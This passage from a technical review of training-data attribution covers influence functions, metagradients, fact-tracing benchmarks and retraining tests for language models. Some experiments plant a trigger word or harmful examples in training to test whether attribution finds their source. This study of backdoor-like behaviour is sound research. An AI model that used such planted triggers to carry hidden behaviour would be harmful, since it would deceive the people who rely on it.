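In every neural network, nearly all of the gap between influence estimates and retraining arose because the estimates approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response. Errors in approximating that quantity contributed little, though they were more noticeable in the transformer, the only language model tested. For the two-hidden-layer network on MNIST, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with fresh retraining, 0.22 with continued training and 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Twenty deletions are too few to estimate any one of these correlations precisely, but the contrast recurs across the architectures. The test was also harder than Koh and Liang's, because it deleted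 randomly chosen examples, which mostly have small effects, whereas theirs deleted the highest-scoring examples, whose effects stand out.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of retraining without an example, and that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not require the retraining effect. The proximal Bregman response describes a model that has learned from the example and then moves away from it while preserving its other predictions. Grosse and colleagues later used this response as the reference for their language-model estimates. However, a claim that an example caused a behaviour does require the retraining effect, because the claim is about a model that never learned from the example. Influence functions also approximate the proximal Bregman response less accurately for groups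 of examples, since the linearisation error rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more of the data.

### Influence that fades

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, asked how long a score stays valid as training continues. They proved that if the Hessian is invertible, a slight change in an example's weight produces a new stationary point (where the gradient is zero) close to the old one, even when the loss is not convex. The influence function approximates that point to first order, but retraining may not end there.

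To see why, follow a small change $\epsilon$ in the weight of example $z$ through gradient descent. After step $t$, the effect on the parameters is

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\epsilon}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\epsilon}-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step. The last term is the direct push from the example. The factor in front carries earlier changes forward, because a model that has moved slightly meets slightly different gradients from then on. TracIn's formula leaves this factor out. Where the loss curves upwards, the factor shrinks old differences, and where it curves downwards, they grow. Schioppa and colleagues found a curvature of about −5 in one of their networks. If that curvature persisted, each step with a learning rate of 0.01 would multiply a difference by 1.05, and a hundred steps would multiply it by about 130.

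Their theorem gives a bound on the distance between the original and altered runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. Such bounds are often much larger than the actual distance, but the distances they measured also grew exponentially, in BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A linear prediction has little value once the distance is large.

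They then tested the predictions directly. From a saved checkpoint, they continued training many times, each time giving one of 32 training examples slightly less weight, and recorded the loss on 16 test examples after every step. For BERT, the scores computed at the checkpoint predicted the changes in loss well for a few steps, but the correlation soon dropped to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and declined steadily. Batch order and all other randomness were identical across runs, so the decline came from the network's sensitivity to small changes.

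Influence scores computed at a checkpoint can still help predict the effect of the next few training steps. When a model misclassified a test example, Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer according to their scores, relabelled them and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples that carried the same wrong label. For the ResNet, the advantage averaged only 2%. These corrections are evidence about what the model would learn next, but they don't show what the examples did during the original training.

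### Further training and distributions over runs

Since 2025, researchers have proposed new references that state more exactly what a score should predict. Dennis Wei and co-workers consider an auditor who has the final model but no record of its training. Their reference is the result of training that model further, adjusted for the effect of extra training alone and averaged over runs. The adjustment addresses the problem that Basu and colleagues encountered on ImageNet. Wei and co-workers show that the familiar gradient methods all approximate this reference in different ways. Methods without curvature sometimes approximated it well, but became less accurate as further training went on. Influence functions were more stable but, to the researchers' surprise, less accurate. An auditor can use further training to measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example without the original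 training code, but not to find which examples seen early in training determined how the model developed.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the distribution of outputs over training runs as their reference, including runs started from scratch. This distribution shows effects that an average would miss. For example, a training example might make a model's answer vary more from run to run without changing the average answer. In this framework, influence functions arise as the limit of differentiating through a long training run.

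One can check that limit along a single direction with curvature $\lambda_k$ near a minimum. A push made $s$ steps before the end of training survives multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda_k)^s$. When the learning rate is small enough for training to be stable, adding up the pushes over a long run gives

$$\eta\sum_{s=0}^{\infty}(1-\eta\lambda_k)^s=\frac{1}{\lambda_k},$$

which is exactly the curvature correction in the influence function. So the correction summarises how later training wears away an example's push, on the assumption that the curvature is constant and positive. Schioppa and colleagues' experiments show what can happen when it is not.

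### Differentiating through the whole run

A developer who can repeat the original run does not need that assumption. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the initial parameters, the batch order and every other source of randomness, so the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. The derivatives it computes, known as metagradients, are therefore exact.

The calculation runs backwards. It starts from the gradient of the behaviour at the end of training, $v_T=\nabla B(\theta_T)$, and carries it back one step at a time:

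$$v_t=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,v_{t+1},\qquad \frac{dB}{dw_z}=-\sum_t \eta_t\,v_{t+1}\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The sum covers the steps that used example $z$. This is still gradient alignment, but it compares the example's gradient with $v_{t+1}$, which accounts for how all later training affects a change made at step $t$. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all training examples, but for only one behaviour.

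The backward pass also needs the parameters from every training step. *GUILD* (2026), which uses the method to choose training data for robots, explains that a naive program would save the whole model at each step. The REPLAY algorithm keeps memory use manageable and, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, takes about as much compute as training itself. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied metagradients to models with up to two billion parameters.

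MAGIC predicts the effect of a deletion by summing the derivatives of the deleted examples, as one sums influence scores. Its near-perfect match with retraining is the strongest reply to the pessimistic results above. If a linear prediction with accurate derivatives matches retraining, the response to those removals must be nearly linear, and much of the earlier failure came from inaccurate derivatives. The predictions are compared with a complete training run without the deleted examples, rather than with an easier substitute such as the proximal Bregman response.

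This seems to conflict with Schioppa and colleagues' finding that small changes grow exponentially. Part of the explanation is that their scores came from one checkpoint, while a metagradient is computed through the whole training run. But if two runs diverge fast enough, even an exact derivative can't predict the effect of any change large enough to matter. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* therefore modifies the training procedure to make it "metasmooth", meaning that its metagradients predict how the model responds to small changes. MAGIC also works only for smooth training procedures, so its accuracy may not carry over to a model that someone else trained without smoothness in mind.

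Several assumptions behind a causal claim remain untested. MAGIC needs a differentiable behaviour, so a badly chosen proxy would give an exact derivative of the wrong quantity. It also extrapolates linearly from the full training set, with all other examples present. If the 99-copies model is trained to its minimum, the metagradient equals the influence function, so MAGIC would underestimate the effect of deleting every copy by the same factor of 100. Accurate predictions for removals that leave many similar examples in place do not show that MAGIC can predict the effect of removing a whole cluster.

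Fixing the randomness in training removes seed noise from the test, but a claim about training in general still requires an average over seeds, because an example may have one effect in one run and the opposite effect in another. *MAGIC* notes that a perfect method for single runs would also give this average if its predictions were averaged over several seeds. This multiplies the compute required, and effects that are exact in each run may still average to almost zero.

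### Exact answers to different questions

More accurate derivatives cannot make scores agree if the scores measure different quantities. Li and colleagues, whose 2026 framework of behaviour, intervention and training process was introduced earlier, measured how much such scores can differ. They used logistic regression on 20,000 training examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They chose this model, whose loss has a single minimum, because they could compute accurate references for it. For each of 1,000 test images, they ranked 1,000 training images by each score and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

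| What they compared | Kendall's $\tau$ | Overlap of top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and upweighting by $10^{-5}$ | 0.980 | 94% |
| Deletion and upweighting by $10^{-3}$ | 0.914 | 79% |
| Deletion and upweighting by $10^{-1}$ | 0.771 | 59% |
| One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
| One training step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 38% |

Deletion and upweighting disagree because the interventions differ in size. If the loss is averaged over the 20,000 examples, an extra weight of $10^{-5}$ is a fifth of a copy of an image, while $10^{-1}$ is 2,000 copies. Adding 2,000 copies is so different from removing one that it is surprising the rankings still agree as well as they do. For small changes in this model, deletion and upweighting have nearly equal and opposite effects.

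The choice between one step and re-optimisation matters far more. Li and colleagues represented re-optimisation by the damped inverse-Hessian response, which is what influence functions estimate. Its ranking was almost unrelated to that of a single step, although both measured effects on the test image's loss. An experiment by Koh and Liang shows how a shared feature can produce such a disagreement. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so any two images overlap, and plain gradient alignment scored every 7 in the training set as helpful for recognising a test 7. With the curvature correction, many of those 7s turned out to be harmful. FashionMNIST pixel values are also never negative, which probably contributes to the low $\tau$ between the two rankings.

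Even so, the two rankings shared 38% of the examples in their top 5%, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Scores can therefore look fairly consistent to someone who inspects only the highest-ranked examples, even if they differ for nearly all the others.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small neural network on CIFAR-10. One step and re-optimisation were again almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.058, but this time deletion and upweighting were too, at −0.052 for a weight of $10^{-3}$. The estimated signs agreed for only about 5% of examples, far below the 50% expected by chance. Opposite signs would be expected if the network had not converged. Further optimisation would then change the loss in the same direction whether an image was deleted or upweighted, and reversing the sign of the deletion effect to make the two comparable would give them opposite signs. If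 so, this result comes more from Bae and colleagues' non-convergence gap than from any difference between deletion and upweighting.

### Language models

Retraining a large language model once for every deleted example is impractical, so researchers have mostly checked whether influence functions find the examples that ought to matter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions usually failed to do so. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two open seven-billion-parameter models, on a mix of ordinary instructions and 20 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then checked whether the top-ranked training example for a harmful output was one of the 20. For Llama, the gradient-based methods were right at least 92% of the time when the mix included 20 ordinary examples, but at most 7%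 of the time, no better than picking at random, when it included 230. Comparing the models' internal representations of the texts, which involves no gradients, succeeded about 96% of the time or more on both models.

The paper gives damping as one cause. When the damping is large compared with most curvatures, the inverse of the damped Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the curvature correction disappears and only gradient alignment remains. This fits the results, in which LiSSA often scored almost the same as a method that uses no Hessian.

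The paper also makes a weaker argument, that parameter changes may not reflect behaviour. Its evidence is that fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data moved the parameters equally far, by 0.13, although only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. But an influence function multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the behaviour, so direction matters as well as distance. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about what one would expect if they had moved at right angles to each other.

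These tests are also biased towards representation similarity. They rest on the assumption that harmful training examples cause the harmful outputs they resemble, which is plausible, but resemblance is what representation similarity measures. The researchers did fine-tune new models on the examples each method selected, and on two of three tasks the models learned more from the examples selected by similarity. This shows that the selected examples are sufficient to teach a skill, but not whether the original model would have lacked the skill without them.

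In the 2026 study, by largely the same researchers, much of the apparent advantage of representation similarity over gradients depended on the task and the proxy. In the test with planted wrong answers, where TracIn had succeeded with a suitable proxy, similarity wrongly picked harmless examples containing the trigger phrase twice as often as random selection did. In another task, similarity alone was no better than chance at finding training examples with incorrect answers, with an average precision of 0.10. When Li and colleagues weighted the similarity by how the loss and the behaviour each responded to the model's output, the average precision rose to 0.98.

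In the same study, influence functions with an explicit Hessian did well in an image test. Li and colleagues gave a fifth of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels and trained a ResNet-18. Removing the tenth of the data that LiSSA ranked as most harmful and retraining from scratch raised test accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, whereas removing random images lowered it. The language-model experiments did not include LiSSA or EK-FAC, so they support gradient-based attribution more than influence functions in the strict sense. Neither study checked individual scores by removing single examples and retraining a language model.

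## Tracing facts that many documents state

Facts are convenient for testing attribution, because a reader can usually recognise a document that states one. If a model answers that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, a good method should rank documents about her birth near the top. Researchers have run such tests for years, with conflicting results. Gradient methods lost to BM25 on some benchmarks and beat it on others. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight, and it uses no information about the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that these benchmarks differ in corpus, queries and task, so nobody could tell which difference mattered.

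### Invented facts with known sources

Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on made-up facts that it can't have learned anywhere else.

The first task, Function Bindings, teaches constant functions, in which a new symbol such as f2 returns another new symbol, v2, for every whole-number input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, each about 140 words long, in seven genres, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The queries take the form "The output of f2(67) is". No document about f2 contains the words "the output of" or uses an input between 1 and 100, the range reserved for queries.

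In the second task, Rule Routings, each rule assigns objects in one category, such as luggage, to a queue called Cedar or Birch based on one of four properties, such as whether the item has a red strap. The documents for a rule all list the same eight worked cases and then state the rule, with wording that varies between documents. The queries use nouns and combinations of properties that never occur in the documents.

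Yu and colleagues mostly used 50 facts and varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. Rule Routings starts at 3 because models trained on one document per rule barely beat chance. For the functions, they also built a version with one distractor for every document. Each distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g2(41) is v2", that uses the query's wording and ends in the same answer but is about a different function.

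The measure is recall, the share of a fact's $N$ source documents that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked documents. A random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors, however large $N$ is. The table gives averages over three training seeds for Function Bindings, except for BM25, which needs only one because it ignores the model.

| Documents per fact | TRAK | TRAK, less compression | EK-FAC | EK-FAC, distractors | BM25, distractors |
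|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as documents are added, and EK-FAC's falls from 0.70 to 0.45. With distractors, TRAK's recall never exceeds 0.01. Plain gradient alignment reaches at most 0.13 even without distractors. On Rule Routings, EK-FAC did best among these attribution scores, at 0.32, while BM25 found every source. The task is easy for BM25 because the symbol f2 occurs only in documents about f2.

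Redundancy explains only part of the decline. At 50 documents per fact, TRAK's recall was 0.07 with its usual compression of each gradient to 4,000 numbers and 0.51 with about 127,000, so much of the collapse came from compression. Training was also fixed at about 1,000 steps, so the model saw a fact's only document 200 times but each of 50 documents only four times. Adding documents therefore also changed how thoroughly the model learned each one.

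### Evidence in a few tokens

To find out why the methods failed, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into contributions from its tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model predicts one at a time. Only a few tokens in a document express the fact, such as v2 in a tutorial about f2. The usual score averages over all tokens, so headings, examples and filler dilute the contribution of those few.

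The loss makes the dilution worse. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p$. The negative log-odds loss is $L_{\text{odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their gradients are

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla L_{\text{odds}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p\,(1-p)},$$

so $\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$. The two point the same way, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token that the model predicts confidently. At $p=0.99$ it is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. A model that has learned the fact predicts v2 confidently in the documents about f2, so the tokens that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the score.

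Yu and colleagues made two changes that work with many gradient methods. They computed document gradients from the log-odds loss and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With distractors and 50 documents per fact, plain gradient alignment had a recall of 0.01 in one trained model. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all tasks, the two changes raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. Rule Routings remained harder, and EK-FAC's recall there rose from 0.19 to 0.55.

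The token scores also explain why the distractors did so well. Averaging favours short texts, and a distractor has about 12 tokens, while a fact document has well over 200. TRAK also weights each document by one minus the average probability of its tokens. This weight was about 0.18 for distractors, which the model predicted poorly, and 0.008 for fact documents, which it had nearly memorised. The weight alone therefore gave distractors a more than twentyfold advantage, regardless of the query.

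The log-odds gradient differs from the cross-entropy gradient that trained the model. Another training step on a well-learned document would move the parameters very little, and the size of the cross-entropy gradient correctly reflects this. The log-odds gradient keeps the direction but discards most of the information about size. This helps in a search for sources, since a source's gradient may be small precisely because the model has already learned from it. However, better search results do not show that the retrieved documents affect the model more.

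### Finding a source and removing it

Finding a training document that states a fact shows that the model could have learned the fact there, but not that the model would have lacked it without that document.

The benchmark contains a test of this because its smaller collections are subsets of the larger ones. Training a model on five documents per function amounts to retraining it without 45 of the 50. Its accuracy on unseen inputs was 100%, the same as with all 50, and with a single document per function it was 89%. The remaining documents were repeated more often to keep the number of training steps the same, so this is not a pure deletion, but the outcome resembles that of the 99 identical copies in the linear model. Recall counts all 50 documents as equally correct answers, although the model was just as accurate without 45 of them.

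In Rule Routings, by contrast, accuracy was 96% with 50 documents per rule and 76% with five, even though all of a rule's documents contain the same eight cases. The extra titles, nouns and wordings evidently helped the model apply the rule to new objects. How much a typical source matters therefore differs between the tasks, and recall doesn't measure this difference.

The same comparison works for the distractors, since each fact document got the same number of passes with or without them. Removing every distractor raised average accuracy at every collection size, for instance from 88% to 100% with five documents per function, though the runs without distractors were half as long and accuracy with them varied a lot between seeds. The distractors as a group therefore did not produce the correct answers, and their high scores reflect a confound. The scores may still correctly predict the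 effect of one more training step. Another step on "The output of g2(41) is v2" could well make v2 more likely after a query with the same wording.

Yu and colleagues tested removal directly on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark of real facts. Its training set has about 1.56 million examples made from sentences in Wikipedia abstracts, with annotations marking which examples state each fact. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. These facts had 11,522 annotated source examples. The researchers used each method to select the same number of examples for removal, then repeated the fine-tuning without them, with eight seeds for each gradient method and three for BM25 and the annotated sources. Control models retrained on the full data answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average. Drops are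 in percentage points below the control.

| Examples removed | Share of annotated sources removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated sources | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 14 |

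Removing every annotated source lowered the score by only 9 points. Removing the examples selected by EK-FAC with both changes lowered it by 46 points, though they included just over a quarter of the annotated sources. Park and colleagues had found the same contrast on this benchmark when they introduced TRAK. BM25 was far better at finding the annotated sources, but removing the examples TRAK selected lowered the score more.

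The repaired scores are better at finding examples whose removal matters, and nearly all of that improvement comes from the log-odds gradients. Selecting the top ten tokens made little difference here, although it helped a lot with the invented facts. About 230 examples were removed at once for each fact, so the results don't show the effect of any single example. The experiment also lacks a matched random control, because the controls had nothing removed, although facts of other kinds lost at most 4 points under any of the removals.

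mT5 may have kept facts after losing every sentence marked as stating them because the annotations missed some sources. It had also been trained on a great deal of web text before this fine-tuning, and may have learned facts that it could not yet produce in the required form. The last column of the table fits the second explanation. Some of the examples that EK-FAC selected teach how to answer a whole kind of question, and removing the selected examples also reduced performance on other facts of that kind. The drop for the 50 chosen facts was still about three times as large, so the selection was partly specific to them.

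### One extra training step

An earlier, larger study had also found a difference between stating a fact and influencing a prediction. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar, a gradient method, and applied it to an eight-billion-parameter language model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus, C4. TrackStar compares gradients by cosine after a curvature correction that also reduces the weight of directions common to all the test questions. Without this reduction, the top results included too many texts that merely resembled the question template.

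In the first test, BM25 and TrackStar ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 facts. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, so it is 1 if the top result always states the fact. BM25 scored 0.592 and TrackStar 0.365.

They then measured influence with a method called tail-patch. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text, using the original training settings, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They repeated this from the same starting point for each of the ten highest-ranked texts and averaged the results. TrackStar's texts raised the probability by 0.90 percentage points, BM25's by 0.41, and the sentences annotated as stating the fact by 0.52. When they searched all of C4, TrackStar's texts again had a larger effect than BM25's, raising the probability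 by 2.11 points compared with 0.83.

A tail-patch is a real intervention, but it measures the effect of one more training step from the finished model, which gradient alignment already estimates. Gradient methods therefore naturally do well on it. Chang and colleagues chose it because they didn't have the resources to repeat the pretraining with texts removed. A sentence that taught the model a fact early in training may have no effect when the model sees it again, because the model already knows the fact.

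The results for known and unknown facts support this reading. When the model already answered correctly, a training step on a sentence stating the fact added 0.32 points, and a step on one of TrackStar's texts added 0.69. When the model answered wrongly, the gains were 1.10 and 1.42. TrackStar's texts thus had more than twice the effect for facts the model already knew, but only about 30% more for facts it had yet to learn. Part of the gap between stating a fact and influencing the model's answer comes from testing after the model has learned the fact.

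The rest seems to come from texts that support a guess. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top-ranked text was a biography of an Ethiopian-American professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model was guessing from the name. In another case, the question was about a man's native language, and the text gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some top results were noise, such as a notice for a podcast episode on 1990s nostalgia when the question was where Cadillac was founded. TrackStar ranked more fact-stating texts near the top for larger models and for models further into training, which suggests that these models rely less on such guesses.

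Chang and colleagues also tested TRAK. It scored 0.401 when choosing the source from about 300 candidates, as in earlier work, but 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences. They traced much of this failure to TRAK's confidence weight, which applies to whole documents instead of single tokens. The same weight later favoured Yu and colleagues' distractors.

### Retraining without a property

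Another way to find out where a behaviour came from is to remove all the training data that plausibly taught it and train again from scratch. Sindlinger and colleagues did this in the grammar experiments described earlier and in a parallel set on facts. Their models use the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. In both sets, they checked the rankings only on test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

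Most of their rankings compare a correct and an incorrect version of each test item, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They subtract a training sentence's score for the incorrect version from its score for the correct one. Both versions have the same topic, length and most of the same wording, so the contributions of these shared features largely cancel. This method requires knowing the right answer and having a suitable wrong one. Without the contrast, the ranking was much worse for reflexives and for words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. For the other properties, the contrast made little difference.

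The table gives the results for the largest models. "Best share" is the share of top-ten sentences that have the property, taken from whichever of the three gradient methods had the highest share.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions | 59% | 45% | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" | 86% | 54% | up to 51% |
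| Reflexives | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public texts | 19% | 15% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | 26% |

Of the four grammatical properties, attribution best recovered the one in "There are few cars", and removing the relevant training sentences reduced accuracy least for that property. Attribution was worst at recovering reflexives, and removing those sentences reduced accuracy by 25 points. How well attribution recovers a property therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much the model depended on those sentences. Part of the difference may be that sentences with "there is" and "there are" are more common than reflexives.

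Facts proved hard to remove. For each Wikipedia fact, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with sentences that mentioned just one of them if that entity was not too common. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points. The filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, about 8% of the total, so it must have gotten roughly 160 right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to competition between answers. For example, removing Warsaw from the data could lead the model to answer Prague when asked for the Czech capital.

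For the facts that the filtered model lost, Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences according to K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC. Only 19% mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned one. Some of the single-entity sentences may have helped to teach the fact, since the filter had removed many of them too, but the share in the table doesn't count them. Others look like artefacts. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and these usually contained a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling of all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Yu and colleagues found a similar advantage for short distractors when they averaged over tokens.

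The main limitation is that Sindlinger and colleagues used a single training seed. The full and filtered models began with the same parameters but saw their data in independently shuffled orders. An unknown number of the 261 losses, and of the roughly 160 gains, may therefore be due to the shuffle rather than the filtering. Any such fact would also distort the attribution results, because the sentences a method is supposed to find would not be the reason the models differ on it. A second model trained on the full Wikipedia corpus in a different order would show how many facts change with the shuffle alone.

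## A planted trigger word in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own training examples, unlike the models in the previous section, which learned from texts that existed before training began. Each response the model produces, called a rollout, receives a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution can find the rollouts that taught a model a new behaviour, and released the test setup as BehaviorTrace.

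Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Training began with a short supervised warm-up on ten examples of the pairing, followed by 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts each. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts received a bonus if they contained QZXBT. About 1,500 of the 16,000 rollouts in a run got the bonus, and an attribution method should find these.

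### How GRPO turns rewards into gradients

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt, here four, and compares them with each other. A response with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

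Suppose one of the four responses earns the bonus of 8 and the other three earn nothing. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 3.46, so the advantages are 1.73 for the boosted response and −0.58 for each of the others. A bonus of 80 would give the same advantages. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the gradient. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, prove that when there are only two possible rewards, their standard deviation within a group limits how large the group's gradient can be. The limit is highest when half the responses succeed.

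Deleting the boosted response leaves three responses with equal rewards, so the whole group's contribution disappears. In GRPO, a rollout's gradient therefore depends on the rest of its group. For this reason, *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which filters rollouts by gradient alignment, uses PPO, an older algorithm that compares each response with a separate network's prediction instead of with the rest of its group.

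### Removing the boosted rollouts

In a closely matched earlier setup, where the bonus was available throughout training, Nautiyal retrained models without the boosted rollouts and measured how often they answered 20 test prompts with QZXBT. The table shows how much this rate fell.

| Rollouts removed | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Equal number of random others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

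The random removals are the matched control that the fact-removal experiment lacked, and the comparison with them is good evidence that the boosted rollouts, as a group, strengthened the behaviour. The measurement is coarse, since the drops were seven, three and six prompts. On seed 0, the model trained without the boosted rollouts still gave the planted answer about 65% of the time, because the warm-up had already taught it the pairing.

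Some boosted rollouts may not have contributed to the model's use of QZXBT. In the main runs, 43% to 47% of the rollouts in the first 200 steps received the bonus. Only about half were eligible, so roughly nine in ten must have contained the word. When all four responses in a group contain it, which of them get the bonus is random. The advantages add up to zero, so the pushes towards and away from the word largely cancel. Groups in which some responses lacked the word probably reinforced it most, but the list of correct answers includes boosted rollouts from both kinds of group.

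### Gradient size without a target

Nautiyal stored one gradient per training step and gave all 16 rollouts in the step the same score, based on how closely that gradient aligned with the gradient for producing QZXBT. Each method then selected as many rollouts as had received the bonus. The table shows what share of the selected rollouts had received it.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
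| Cosine with the target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size, no target | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random choice from all steps | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Random choice from the first 200 steps | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

The targeted scores performed at more than four times chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well overall and slightly better on two seeds. Picking at random from the steps before step 200 could have beaten every method, and it requires knowing only that the bonus ended at that step.

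This happened because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which gives every group with varying rewards an update of similar scale. The size of a step's gradient therefore mostly depends on how many of its four groups varied. The bonus created much of that variation, so large gradients marked the steps where Nautiyal had intervened, regardless of what the model was learning from them. Within the first 200 steps, every method came within about 0.03 of random selection. Even a perfect ranking of steps would have reached only 0.55 to 0.58, because boosted and ordinary rollouts in the same step shared one gradient.

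Gradient size also distorted scores in the fact-tracing experiments, where well-learned documents had small gradients. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) proposed scaling all gradients to the same length, as cosine similarity does, but this can't help with a zero gradient, which has no direction to compare. Changing the training procedure might help. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system that keeps sampling prompts until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. With no empty groups, gradient size would probably be a weaker indicator of where a bonus had been active.

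### Fluency and unstable results

To compare rollouts within a group, Nautiyal needed a gradient for each one. The training logs did not contain the text of the rollouts, so Nautiyal generated new responses from models saved at step 100. The models had not been trained on these responses, so the experiment could test only whether a score ranks responses containing QZXBT above responses to the same prompt that lack it. Nautiyal measured the share of such pairs that a score ordered correctly, which would be 0.5 by chance.

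Fluency, measured as the average log-probability the model gives to a response's tokens, did at least as well as every gradient score on the same responses. For seed 2, fluency ordered 72.4% of pairs correctly, gradient size 72.1%, and two versions of cosine similarity 66.9% and 65.2%. By step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so the model gave a low probability to responses without it. Any score that tracks fluency will therefore seem to detect the behaviour.

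Nautiyal next used a linear fit to remove the part of each score that was predictable from fluency. The new target was the difference between the gradients of two sentences that differed only in the trigger word. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

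The three runs had identical settings, but only size beat chance on seed 0, only direction did on seed 1, and both did on seed 2. Nautiyal had required in advance that direction beat both chance and size, with a reasonably narrow interval, and no seed met that standard. With new responses from the same seed-1 model, the result for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, below the entire first interval. That interval came from resampling a single set of responses, so it did not account for variation between sets.

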